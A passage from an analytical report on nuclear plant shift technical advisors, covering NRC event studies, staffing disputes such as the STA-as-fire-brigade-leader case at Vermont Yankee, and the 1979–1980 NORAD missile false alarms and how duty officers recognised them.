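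The operators noticed water collecting in a relief tank. They thought the pressurizer's relief valves were leaking and the loop had no pressure. They hadn't looked at a nearby gauge on the heat removal system, which showed high pressure. An engineer who had come to the control room on other business saw the reading and pointed it out. He also remembered an NRC notice about accidents in which high-pressure water gets into a system built for lower pressure.

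This was what the NRC's task force had hoped for in 1979. The engineer hadn't come up with the crew's explanation, understood the system and had read about relevant events at other plants. But he wasn't the STA, and the rule for STAs didn't cover cold shutdown, which includes some of the hours when an engineer could have been most useful. The NRC analysts pointed out that events during shutdown can be harder to diagnose. Many automatic protections are off, equipment is out for maintenance, and the instruments may not suit the conditions.

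The crew at Prairie Island, in Minnesota, also had an engineer in the control room, but he did not prevent the event of 20 February 1992. The crew was draining water from a shut-down reactor. They read the water level from a clear plastic tube and corrected it by hand for nitrogen pressure in the system, but their rounding made the result too inaccurate to be safe. A new electronic gauge should have been showing a level by then, but it stayed off the top of its scale.

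The engineer was there to help with the draining and to check that gauge. After about two hours, he discussed the gauge with a technician and decided to inspect its valves. Before he could finish, the reactor lost its cooling because the water had fallen too low. The temperature reached 221 degrees Fahrenheit before the crew restored cooling. Like George Kunder at Three Mile Island, he had noticed the right anomaly. But he investigated it while the draining continued, although it was a reason to stop draining.

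In their discussion of the STA, the analysts used Catawba, Crystal River and Monticello to show the value of an outside view. They didn't mention the engineer at Prairie Island, whose case makes the record less impressive. An outsider's chance of catching what the crew has missed depends on what he is looking at and whether he thinks to interrupt.

Another event shows how easily a second check can lose its independence. In March 1991, maintenance workers at Oconee, in South Carolina, had to seal a pipe before technicians tested a valve. They sealed the wrong pipe because someone had written the wrong valve number on the wall above it. Other workers were supposed to check the work independently, but the same label misled them. When the technicians opened the valve, water drained out and the reactor lost cooling for about 18 minutes. Under Swain and Guttmann's handbook, the second check would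 have high or complete dependence on the first, even though different people did it.

The Oconee operators found the leak quickly and stopped it. But they believed they had several hours before the water would boil, though a later calculation gave about 40 minutes. They were relying on a temperature reading from a pipe with no water flowing through it. An engineer who understood heat transfer well could have caught that error too.

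### Comparing the more and less successful crews

Reason sorted the 13 events from 1990 and 1991 by whether the crew was more or less successful, then looked for factors that separated the two groups. He counted a crew as more successful if it wasn't deceived by misleading readings and brought the plant to a safe state fairly quickly. He counted it as less successful if misdiagnosis or inappropriate action delayed the recovery.

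The NRC analysts then added three of the four events from 1992, and a further factor for problems with controls and displays. They left out Palo Verde, in Arizona, where most of the alarms had failed, because they couldn't place it clearly in either group. Their results were as follows:

| Factor | Less successful events (10) | More successful events (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure problems | 10 | 0 |
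| Training problems | 7 | 2 |
| Unusual plant conditions | 7 | 2 |
| Teamwork problems | 6 | 1 |
| Organizational problems | 6 | 0 |
| Problems with controls and displays | 6 | 3 |
| Early morning | 4 | 0 |

The perfect split on procedures looks doubtful, because the analysts themselves described procedure problems in some of the successful events. At Nine Mile Point, in New York, the procedure for losing compressed air mainly covered a total loss, but the plant had a partial one. At Oconee, the instructions for sealing the pipe didn't explain how to find the right pipe. The analysts may have counted a procedure problem only when it hurt the crew's response. If so, the factor partly measures the outcome it is supposed to explain. People who know a crew did badly are also likely to look harder for faults in its procedures.

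The type of STA isn't one of the factors, and the NRC never tabulated it. But the analysts described the STA's position in ten of the 16 events they rated. The next table, compiled for this report, combines those descriptions with the analysts' ratings.

| Type of STA | More successful | Less successful |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 3: Diablo Canyon, Waterford, Fort Calhoun | 1: Crystal River |
| Dual-role | 0 | 6: Dresden, Braidwood, Quad Cities (twice), LaSalle, Monticello |
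| Not stated | 3: Nine Mile Point, Millstone, Oconee | 3: Peach Bottom, Catawba, Prairie Island |

At first sight, this result strongly favours the dedicated STA. If the type of STA made no difference and the three successes were distributed at random among the ten events where the type is known, all three would involve dedicated STAs only one time in 30.

But that calculation treats the ten events as independent, and five of them happened at Commonwealth Edison plants, which organized shifts the same way and probably shared much of their training. If the company counts once, there are only six cases, and the evidence is weak because chance alone would produce the same pattern one time in five.

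The organizational factor in the first table has the same problem. Its six less successful events are the five at Commonwealth Edison and the one at Prairie Island. The analysts criticized Commonwealth Edison's whole arrangement, in which one senior operator changed roles, the supervisor took on several jobs at once, and the foremen were often outside the control room. A plant could use a dual-role STA without adopting the other parts of that arrangement.

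Differences in procedures could also explain the results. All six events with dual-role STAs had procedure problems, while the analysts found none in the three successful events with dedicated STAs. Crystal River had both a dedicated STA and procedure problems, and its crew did badly. No crew in the table had both a dual-role STA and good procedures, so nobody can tell from these events whether the STA or the procedures mattered more.

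The ratings also apply to the crew, not the advisor. Diablo Canyon, Waterford and Fort Calhoun count as successes for crews with dedicated STAs, but as far as the accounts show, their operators got the main diagnosis right without the STA's help. Dresden is better evidence against the dual role than the count of six failures to none, because the analysts could describe how the role change left the supervisor without a check.

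### Why there is so little other evidence

Most accounts of plant events concentrate on equipment, so they don't show whether advisors caught the crew's mistakes. Utilities have to send the NRC a report after a significant event. When the NRC analysts compared some of these reports with their own, they sometimes found it hard to tell that both described the same event. According to the NRC's catalogue entry for the Dresden study, the utility's report covered only equipment, so a reader wouldn't learn from it that the STA had been on the telephone.

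The second-hand story about the shift technical advisor at Ginna is better evidence of how the crew used him than of whether he could have caught a mistake.

A later NRC review, *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (Gertman, Halbert and colleagues, 2002), covered more events but wasn't about the STA. It identified 270 human errors in 37 events. Errors made before the event, in work such as maintenance or design, were about four times as common as errors made while responding to it. An STA who joins the crew only after an alarm comes too late to prevent most of the earlier errors. The isolated sensors at Catawba and the mislabelled pipe at Oconee are typical examples.

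This gives some support to the less disputed half of the STA's job, studying operating experience. Someone who did that work well could remove some causes of crew mistakes in advance, whether or not they were also in the control room during accidents.

A simulator experiment could test the emergency role much better. Researchers could give crews an accident that looks like something else, assign an independent STA to half of the crews, and count how many in each group found the right explanation. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison. NuScale's trials came closest, but the company removed half the crew along with the STA. The Halden research that Dennis Bley cited doesn't show how a crew with an advisor compares with one without.

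Researchers can study difficult diagnoses in a simulator, as Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) did for the NRC in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. Finding enough crews is harder. Suppose that half of all crews stayed wrong without an STA and only a quarter did with one, which would be a very large benefit. If each crew did one run, researchers would still need roughly 55 crews in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. With five or six crews at each plant, they would have to borrow every crew from about 20 plants. Repeated runs would reduce the number of crews needed, but crews would soon learn to expect a trick.

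## Were separate advisors informed, free of other duties and listened to?

The dedicated STAs in the events of 1990 to 1992 had few wrong diagnoses to correct, so those events can't show whether a separate engineer is worth having. Such an engineer can correct a crew only if he knows what state the plant is in, has no other urgent job, and works with a supervisor who will listen. In the early 1990s the NRC staff found plants that fell short on each of these conditions. The staff warned the utilities, but the NRC made no new rule.

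### The 1991 survey

The staff were worried by what they had seen in their studies of plant events, and in May 1991 they surveyed how plants were using their STAs. They reported the results to the commissioners the following January in SECY-92-026. Partlow (1992) enclosed a copy of the paper with a letter to the owner of the Vermont Yankee plant, *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader*.

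| Arrangement in May 1991 | Reactors | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-role STAs only | 32 | 29% |
| Dedicated STAs | 79 | 71% |
| Dedicated STAs who were on call | 20 | 18% |
| Dedicated STAs whose duties did not include both reading the plant's logs and joining shift handovers | 15 | 14% |

The NRC had preferred the dual role since 1985, but more than five years later most reactors still had dedicated STAs. Some utilities had also failed to make changes to their STA programmes that they had told the NRC they planned.

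The last two rows of the table may overlap, because an engineer who sleeps elsewhere on site could easily miss the handovers too. Between 20 and 35 of the 79 reactors therefore had at least one of these weaknesses. At the other 44 or more, according to the job descriptions, the dedicated STA worked on shift, read the logs and took part in handovers. So critics of the dedicated STA couldn't fairly treat the uninformed engineer as typical, though the problem was common enough to matter.

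On-call STAs still generally had ten minutes to reach the control room, and some were on call for 24 hours at a time, with sleeping quarters inside the plant. At a plant with eight-hour shifts, three crews would work during one such period. The engineer belonged to none of them, which gave him considerable independence. He might notice something that one crew had forgotten to tell the next, but only if he was awake and keeping track of the plant's condition.

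An on-call engineer who arrives after ten minutes also has to find out what has happened. The quickest way is to ask the crew, but they will give him their own explanation along with the facts, and hearing it as soon as he arrives can make him much less independent of them. He could read the instruments and logs first, but that takes longer, and he may not know which pumps were out of service before the event.

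The NRC was partly responsible for this arrangement. It had allowed on-call STAs in October 1979 and, in an early account of the post, described the advisor as "available on-call". In SECY-92-026, the staff acknowledged that they had accepted the practice because they thought an on-call engineer could do the job. They told the commissioners that the practice didn't appear to meet the intent of the 1985 policy, which called for a dedicated STA to take an active part in the shift.

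In several cases the plant's licence conditions described the STA as a member of the shift, although the engineer was only on call. The staff raised this with those utilities. They also recognized that other STAs, including dual-role ones, might not be in the control room all the time.

### Training and trust

Many utilities trained their STAs separately from the crews they would advise. The NRC staff objected that simulator training works best when it matches conditions in the plant. They thought an STA assigned to a shift should train with that shift and join its crew in the simulator for the operators' requalification examinations. The NRC had begun checking how utilities used STAs in those examinations.

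The advantage of separate training is that the engineer doesn't pick up all of the crew's habits. If a crew has learned in the simulator, as at Dresden, to expect a stuck valve to lead to a much worse accident, an engineer who attended the same sessions will probably expect it too. But an engineer who trains alone gets no practice at interrupting the crew's supervisor, and the supervisor can't learn how often the engineer is right.

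The example from Swain and Guttmann's handbook gives some idea of how much independence a plant could afford to give up. In that example, the crew misdiagnoses 50 of 1,000 abnormal events, and the advisor is as accurate as the crew. Suppose that training apart leaves the advisor with low dependence on the crew, but that the supervisor accepts only half of the advisor's correct objections. The advisor would get the right answer in about 45 of the 50 events, and the supervisor would correct about 23 of them. If training together made the advisor more dependent, the supervisor would have to accept a larger share of the correct objections to do equally well:

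| Dependence on the crew | Crew errors the advisor would not share, out of 50 | Share the supervisor would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 50% |
| Moderate | 41 | 55% |
| High | 24 | 95% |

The 50% starting point is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on it. A small loss of independence is worth accepting if it makes the supervisor slightly more willing to listen, but a large loss is almost impossible to make up for. This supports the NRC staff's advice to train the STA with the crew, provided the STA remains an engineer with a separate job.

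The supervisor also has to become better at judging the advice, since always siding with the advisor would leave as many errors as before. Working through simulated accidents together is probably the best way to learn which of the advisor's doubts to take seriously.

According to the paper that Partlow enclosed, the NRC's studies of plant events showed that staff at several plants with dedicated STAs appeared to lack confidence in them. The paper doesn't give the number of plants or the reasons, and there is no sign that anyone asked crews about this systematically.

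No supervisor in the events covered in the previous section rejected a correct diagnosis from an STA, so the record doesn't show that crews ignored good advice. At some plants, the crew may have been right to have little confidence in a young engineer who rarely came to the control room.

At some plants, the STA reported to a manager outside the operations department. The NRC staff thought this could make the STA more objective about certain operational issues, but that plants had to balance that benefit against the need for the control room crew to accept the STA.

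The reporting line matters mainly before and after an event, because during one the STA advises the shift supervisor no matter whom he reports to. An engineer whose promotion depends on the operations manager has a reason not to embarrass the operations department, but one who reports elsewhere may seem to the operators more like an inspector. The staff's advice was a sensible judgment about organizations, but they didn't compare how the two kinds of engineer performed.

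### Other jobs during an event

Even a well-informed and trusted engineer cannot help diagnose an event if the supervisor sends him to do something else. A supervisor who is short of people sees somebody with no operating duties as available for other work.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-77* (1991) describes a lightning strike on the switchyard at Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, shortly before midnight on 15 June 1991. The strike started a fire, cut off outside power and the normal telephones, and caused the reactor to shut down. The people on shift then had to classify the emergency, notify the authorities, follow the emergency procedures and send a fire brigade at the same time. Two of the brigade's five members never went to the fire because they were needed to start a steam-driven pump that supplied water to the boilers. The shortage of people contributed to the plant's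 failure to notify Vermont and Massachusetts on time.

The supervisor sent the STA to the central alarm station, where a telephone still worked, to report to the plant manager. The control room telephones had failed, and the crew had by then stabilized the plant for the first time, so it was reasonable to send someone who understood what was going on. But this took the advisor out of the control room during an event that involved a fire, a power failure and a reactor shutdown. The dual-role STA at Dresden had also ended up on the telephone, so a plant could lose either a separate or a dual-role advisor this way.

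In the same notice, the NRC described a hydrogen fire in the main generator at Maine Yankee that April. Although a senior operator and auxiliary operators from another shift happened to be available immediately, the control room staff were overloaded. The plant failed to notify some key members of its emergency organization. The NRC pointed out that its minimum staffing numbers covered only licensed operators and did not account for all the other jobs a plant might give them.

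A staff shortage can also affect the operators an advisor is supposed to watch. On 31 December 1992, an electrical fault shut down both reactors at Sequoyah, in Tennessee, which shared a control room. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-44* (1993), the shift had five licensed senior operators, including the STA, but only three reactor operators. Two of the three were on Unit 1, which responded normally. The third had to do all the recovery work on Unit 2, and that reactor cooled more than it should have.

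The procedure called for emergency boration, a way of adding boron to the reactor water to hold down the chain reaction. The assistant supervisor for Unit 2 used the normal method instead, partly because the emergency method would have tied up his only reactor operator. An STA might have questioned that choice. The NRC didn't report whether this one did, or how he divided his attention between two reactors in trouble at once. But Sequoyah had plenty of senior people that night and too few people to work the controls. The plant had run one of its units with a single reactor operator 12 times that month, but had never trained a crew in the simulator to work that way.

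### The fire brigade at Vermont Yankee

The longest argument over an STA's other duties concerned Vermont Yankee, a plant with one boiling water reactor. Its owner wanted the STA to lead the fire brigade. The NRC disapproved in 1981 and still disapproved in 1992, though it continued to allow the practice.

In *Staffing of Fire Brigade*, Stephen Hanauer (1981), who ran the NRC's human factors division, worked through the staffing problem for a typical plant with one reactor. He assumed a shift of six: a shift supervisor, two reactor operators, two auxiliary operators and an STA. The fire rules barred the shift supervisor from the brigade. One reactor operator had to stay at the controls, and one auxiliary operator had to be free to carry out orders from the control room. Hanauer thought the STA had to be available to the control room too.

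That left two people, but the rules required at least three members of the brigade, including its leader, to know the plant's safety systems well enough to understand how a fire, or the water used to fight it, might affect them. A plant that followed Hanauer's advice was therefore at least one qualified person short.

Hanauer's solution was to use the second senior operator whom plants would need from July 1982. If that operator went to a fire, the shift supervisor could temporarily take over the operator's control room duties. This depended on the plant also having a separate STA. But under the policy the NRC adopted four years later, a plant could make the shift supervisor the STA. In a fire, one person might be directing the control room, running the whole site and assessing the accident.

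Vermont Yankee's own plans made the shortage worse. In April 1981, L. H. Haider, a vice president, set out the company's case for smaller shifts than the NRC wanted in *TMI Action Plan Item III.A.1.2* (Haider, 1981). He wrote that the night shift had typically had five people: three licensed operators and two auxiliary operators. In 1980 the company had added an STA and a technician who covered both radiation protection and chemistry. Another licensed operator would bring the shift to eight by July 1982.

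The NRC wanted ten people, including a second technician and a communicator to handle calls to the authorities. Haider thought neither addition was necessary. He wanted the shift supervisor to make the first call to the NRC personally, because the company had learned from Three Mile Island how much the quality of information mattered. Someone else could then act as a "phone holder" and pass messages.

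Haider had a fair point about quality, since a communicator who doesn't understand the plant can spread confusion. But his plan put the supervisor on the telephone early in an emergency. He also relied on more than 20 years of experience at Yankee Rowe, whose night shifts had been the same size. Ten years later, the staff at Yankee Rowe couldn't keep up with the calls, the procedures and the fire. The NRC's account makes his confidence look misplaced, though it isn't a direct test of Haider's shift of eight because it doesn't give the number of people on shift that night.

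He opposed a strict time limit for extra staff to reach the plant in an emergency. With an STA on shift and better-trained operators, he wrote, it would make no measurable difference whether a person arrived in 35 minutes or 45. Four weeks later, on 12 May, the company asked permission to use the STA as fire brigade leader until the end of July 1982. That request is hard to reconcile with his argument, because in a fire the STA who was supposed to make up for the wait would be outside the control room.

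Other engineers could have filled in. Haider's table of travel times lists ten reactor engineers and STAs, four of whom could reach the plant within 15 minutes and another five within 30. They would have been useful in a long emergency, but they couldn't have advised the supervisor in the first few minutes, because each would have had to be called and then travel to the plant.

The NRC answered on 21 July 1981 that it still did not approve of STAs serving on the fire brigade, because a fire could easily upset the reactor and an STA fighting it couldn't respond to the control room. But the agency recognized that trained people were hard to find and said it was "reluctantly willing" to allow the practice until no later than 1 July 1982. It repeated that a shift needed ten people. Any of them could join the brigade except the shift supervisor, the STA, one control room operator and one auxiliary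 operator.

By that count, a ten-person shift had six people available to fight a fire. Vermont Yankee's planned shift of eight had four, one too few for a brigade of five like Yankee Rowe's unless the company used security guards. The dispute over the STA was therefore largely about the two-person difference in shift size.

The company held to its position in Vermont Yankee's *Shift Staffing* (1981), a letter of 21 September. Its manager of operations wrote that the company had been "very surprised" to see the NRC demand ten people again. He complained that the NRC's staff had overlooked or ignored the company's earlier explanations, and said it would be unconscionable to neglect the experience of people who ran nuclear plants.

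In June 1982 the company warned that the STA might have to keep leading the fire brigade after the deadline, depending on how many candidates passed their operator licensing examinations. The NRC replied on 13 July, after the deadline. It understood that the examination results were now in, and asked the company to propose a plan for filling the fire brigade job.

The subject came up again in about 1990, and the NRC and the company discussed it in meetings and letters for a year and a half. By then the company no longer defended the practice as a stopgap. It argued that if an event involved a fire, leading the brigade was the best use of the STA's knowledge.

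Having the shift technical advisor lead the fire brigade has some merit. The brigade leader makes decisions that affect safety, such as which equipment to protect and where to spray water, and an engineer who knows the safety systems should make them well. During a small fire in a building with no important equipment, the advisor's absence from the control room would matter little.

Nobody knows at the start which kind of fire it is. A fire that damages cables can disable equipment and give the operators false readings, so the crew may most need help with diagnosis when the STA is elsewhere in the plant wearing breathing apparatus. In April 1992 Partlow told the company that the two jobs were incompatible, essentially because the STA might have to assess an accident that the fire had caused.

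The NRC was reviewing its STA policy for all plants, and Partlow wrote that the staff planned no further action against Vermont Yankee for the time being, though it might ask the plant to change the practice once the review was complete.

### Why the NRC made no new rule

The staff had promised the commissioners a recommendation by the autumn of 1992 on whether to change the STA policy, but delivered it in July 1993, in the paper SECY-93-193. According to *Issue 175*, the NRC's later summary of the staffing question, the staff again reported that 20 of the 79 dedicated STAs were on call, and doubted that an on-call engineer could keep adequately informed about the state of the plant. The staff also reported that some utilities gave the STA a second job during an event, such as leading the fire brigade or handling communications.

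The summary refers to 79 sites, where the original paper referred to reactors. The figures are otherwise identical, so the staff were probably reusing the 1991 survey, and the 1993 paper is not evidence that nothing had changed in two years.

That October the NRC sent utilities Information Notice 93-81, which warned about STAs with competing duties. An information notice asks utilities to consider whether a problem applies to their plants but doesn't require them to do anything. The review that might have settled the Vermont Yankee dispute therefore led to a warning about the disputed practice but no rule against it.

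Meanwhile, the NRC had started to look at the broader question of whether plants had enough people on shift for everything that had to be done in an emergency. The utilities' trade body, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, got answers from 110 of 113 licence holders after the Yankee Rowe notice. In December 1992 it told the NRC that 93% had reviewed their staffing in response, and that the others had done so recently. Some had added people, shared out duties more evenly or changed equipment to reduce operators' work. All the respondents said their current staffing was adequate for events like those at Maine Yankee and Yankee Rowe.

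Operators were less sure. In June 1993 the NRC staff told the commissioners that its own survey had found operators at some plants who worried about having enough people for certain complex events. The two surveys are compatible, because managers may count enough people for the jobs on a list, while operators know that several of those jobs must be done in the same five minutes.

The NRC commissioned Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York, to look more closely. According to the NRC's *Information Notice 95-48* (1995), the researchers first reviewed events in which staffing had been a factor. These had typically happened outside normal working hours with the reactor at power. In emergency exercises, shift supervisors and senior operators seemed more likely to be overloaded than reactor operators. This is a problem for the dual role, which gives another job to someone in the group most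 likely to be overloaded.

Two-person teams then visited seven plants of different ages and designs. They read the plants' documents, interviewed staff, and had people talk through two accidents step by step. One was a fire that led to a reactor shutdown with complications. The other was either a fire that forced everyone out of the control room or a complete loss of AC power. The teams also had staff walk through particular tasks outside the control room.

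None of the seven utilities had used a systematic method to decide how many people it needed, although the NRC noted that such methods were available. This makes the industry's reassurances less convincing. The Brookhaven teams also found that utilities often assigned emergency tasks that no regulation required, and that five of the seven put licensed operators on the fire brigade. Plants with reactors from the same manufacturer made very different decisions in the same scenario. The plants generally had more people on shift than the minimum, but all were trying to cut costs.

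The plants had volunteered, so they may have been better staffed than most. A talk-through also can't reproduce the confusion of a real event. The published findings don't compare on-call STAs with those on shift, or dedicated STAs with dual-role ones. The NRC had first asked whether advisors were in a position to advise, but by the time it had a study, it was asking whether there were enough people to do the work, especially the jobs outside the control room.

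The NRC had added the subject to its list of generic safety issues in February 1996, as Issue 175, and it closed the issue that June without new requirements. It acknowledged that occasional events still raised doubts about staffing and the division of tasks. But the staff believed there was "insufficient basis" for a regulatory analysis (a comparison of a proposed requirement's safety benefit with its cost) that would support action at all plants. They would keep watching for problems and deal with them plant by plant.

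The NRC based this decision on the strength of the evidence, which doesn't mean it had found on-call STAs or fire-fighting STAs acceptable. The cost of a rule would have been easy to estimate because it was essentially salaries. To estimate the benefit, the staff would have needed to know how often an informed, undistracted advisor prevents a mistake, which nobody had measured. A requirement for better advisors was therefore bound to fail this kind of test, whether or not it would have made plants safer.

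Dealing with the problem plant by plant also had a weakness, because it could leave the problem unresolved for years. The NRC had been doing that at Vermont Yankee since 1981, and after 11 years its position was clear, but the STA was still leading the fire brigade.

### The French safety engineer

France also created a post for a safety engineer in response to Three Mile Island, but kept the engineer outside the operating crew. EDF, which runs the country's nuclear power plants, has built the post around a daily routine in which the engineer and the shift manager assess the plant's safety separately and then compare their conclusions. In a recruitment notice for its Dampierre plant, south of Paris, EDF describes an independent assessment made "en confrontation" with the operations engineers. The phrase means comparing two accounts and doesn't imply a quarrel, although EDF also asks the engineer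 in the notice to challenge the operating departments.

Onisep, the French public careers service, says nuclear safety engineers may report to the head of a site's safety and quality department. It also says people usually get a job at a plant after several years of experience and compulsory internal training, so EDF should have less of the trouble American utilities had with new graduates. As the arrangement is usually described, the engineer also follows a separate monitoring procedure in an accident, and any disagreement the engineer and shift manager can't resolve goes to plant management.

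The daily comparison looks like a good answer to the problems the NRC found. An engineer who has to form a view of the plant every day will know which equipment is out of service, and the shift manager gets many chances to learn how good the engineer's judgment is while nothing urgent is happening. Girin and Journé (1997) argued in *La conduite d'une centrale nucléaire au quotidien*, a talk based on research at a French plant, that safety depends largely on everyday operation. If so, an engineer who disagrees with the shift manager during routine operation may do more good than one who waits for an accident.

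There seems to be no published count of how often the safety engineer changed a shift manager's mind or turned out to be right, and no comparison with plants that lack the post. *Rapport IGSNR 2022* (Casabianca, 2023), the annual review by EDF's inspector general for nuclear safety, contains a hint of friction. Jean Casabianca, a retired admiral, headed his chapter on the company's independent safety staff "retrouver l'agilité" ("regaining agility"), which suggests that he thought they had lost some of it.

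## Who diagnosed the missile warning false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983?

The people running the warning process recognized these false alarms themselves. In 1979 and 1980, duty officers in American command posts concluded within minutes that the attacks on their screens weren't real. In 1983, the shift commander at a Soviet satellite station did the same. Accounts of the alarms mention no independent analyst, meaning someone in the warning centre who judges whether a warning is valid but doesn't run the process. The Americans had a different kind of independence, because several command posts received some of the sensor data directly and could compare it with the central computers' output.

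### From a detection to a judgment

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the American process for the Senate Armed Services Committee. In a Soviet attack, it would have worked roughly like this:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch.
2. Radars pick up the missiles themselves. The Pave Paws radars see missiles from submarines within minutes, and the BMEWS radars see intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) several minutes later.
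3. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters inside a Colorado mountain, analyse the data and send the results to three other command posts.
4. Duty officers at all four posts discuss the data in a telephone conference.
5. NORAD's commander judges whether North America is under threat.

The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, ran one of the other posts, in Nebraska. The remaining two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its backup in Maryland. An ICBM would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine could take much less.

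Some natural events resemble a rocket in infrared satellite data but are unlikely to cause a false radar detection as well, so officers wanted both kinds of evidence. The satellites and Pave Paws sent their data directly to all four posts, while the other sensors sent theirs only to NORAD. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays of a submarine attack, one direct and one from NORAD, but relied on NORAD for BMEWS radar data.

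The lowest-level conference, the missile display conference, was among duty officers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites and quickly told the others whether a launch was a threat. If it might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

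In the first half of 1980 there were 2,228 missile display conferences, about 12 a day, and only 69 of them concerned a possible threat to North America. The duty officers therefore constantly practiced dismissing harmless signals, while an STA at a nuclear plant might wait years for a real emergency. But nearly all the routine conferences began with something a sensor had detected, so officers had much less practice with false attack warnings generated by the computers themselves, which NORAD thought occurred two or three times a year.

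### The exercise that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The computers automatically passed it on to the other command posts. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained what had happened in a report to President Carter, which Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brown's timings and those in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* give this sequence:

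| Minutes after the attack appeared | What happened |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | Officials at SAC and the Pentagon notice readings that don't fit a real mass attack |
| About 1 | Inconsistencies begin to emerge at NORAD |
| 3 | The test data stops |
| Under 6 | A threat assessment conference judges the warning false, according to Brown |
| 8 | NORAD is confident that no attack is under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation |

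The last two times may refer to different decisions. According to a headline from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, but that contradicts both other accounts.

The officials at SAC and the Pentagon had direct data from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no attack. NORAD's own display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them detected none. Anyone watching only the computer's summary would have had no good reason to doubt it. The doubters were part of the warning process, since their jobs included calling conferences and alerting forces. But most of them were outside the headquarters where the error had started, and their evidence hadn't passed through its computers.

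Recognizing the error didn't stop the response. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's command aircraft for nuclear war, without the president on board. Brown said that no US nuclear forces went on higher alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs after receiving the warning. Both accounts could be true if the crews prepared without a formal change of alert level.

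Brown found the episode reassuring overall because people had overridden a computer's mistake. He and NORAD had an obvious interest in that conclusion. NORAD's briefers told Senator Hart that their officers had seen a "very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start, but Brown had written that the staff couldn't immediately identify it as false. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces both documents.

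According to the National Security Archive, software for testing NORAD's new computers had somehow transferred its data to the regular display. The Archive therefore calls the popular story that someone loaded the wrong tape a distortion. UPI (2019) tells a version of that story, blaming a lieutenant colonel for putting a war games tape into the live system.

Investigators spent four months looking for the cause. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, told the Air Force's chief of staff that they hadn't been able to reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of money.

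### The chip that sent twos

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines. The timeline below combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, and a NORAD chronology (Budura 1980, in *3/6 June False Indications*).

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
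|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| Under 2 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| About 4 | With the display clear again, the crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
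| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command starts an emergency launch of its flying command post |
| About 28 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's staff had called NORAD soon after the first display, and NORAD told them it had no sign of a launch. Air Force staff later told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data was wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different attacks. At one point the Pentagon's display showed that 220 ICBMs had already landed, which people there could tell was false.

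The officers who doubted the warning were again the ones on watch. SAC's controller had to judge the warning, but he also had standing instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, so he could have to sound the alarm even if he thought the display was probably wrong. Hart and Goldwater called his order prudent, since the crews had only minutes to escape a real attack and starting the engines did not commit anyone to launching one.

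The threat assessment conference is harder to defend. According to the senators, the Pentagon's duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically started protective measures, so the Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was happening. In Washington, the president's airborne command post had taxied into position, but a senior watch officer held it there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

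A well-known story about Brzezinski may date from this night. Robert Gates, who had worked for him, wrote that an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes, and the National Security Archive placed the calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June, which better fits the hour of the calls.

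NORAD's screens had been correct throughout. Their data came by a different route from the messages NORAD sent out, and NORAD had no display of those messages. Its officers could say that the sensors had detected no missiles, but they could not explain why SAC's screens showed 2,020.

Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, when SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed six and the backup post's showed 2,020. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. About three and a half minutes after the first display, NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the warning, and the missile display conference ended half a minute later. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC didn't end its alert until the 17th minute. NORAD had installed software after 3 June to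 catch the error, but it didn't work in time.

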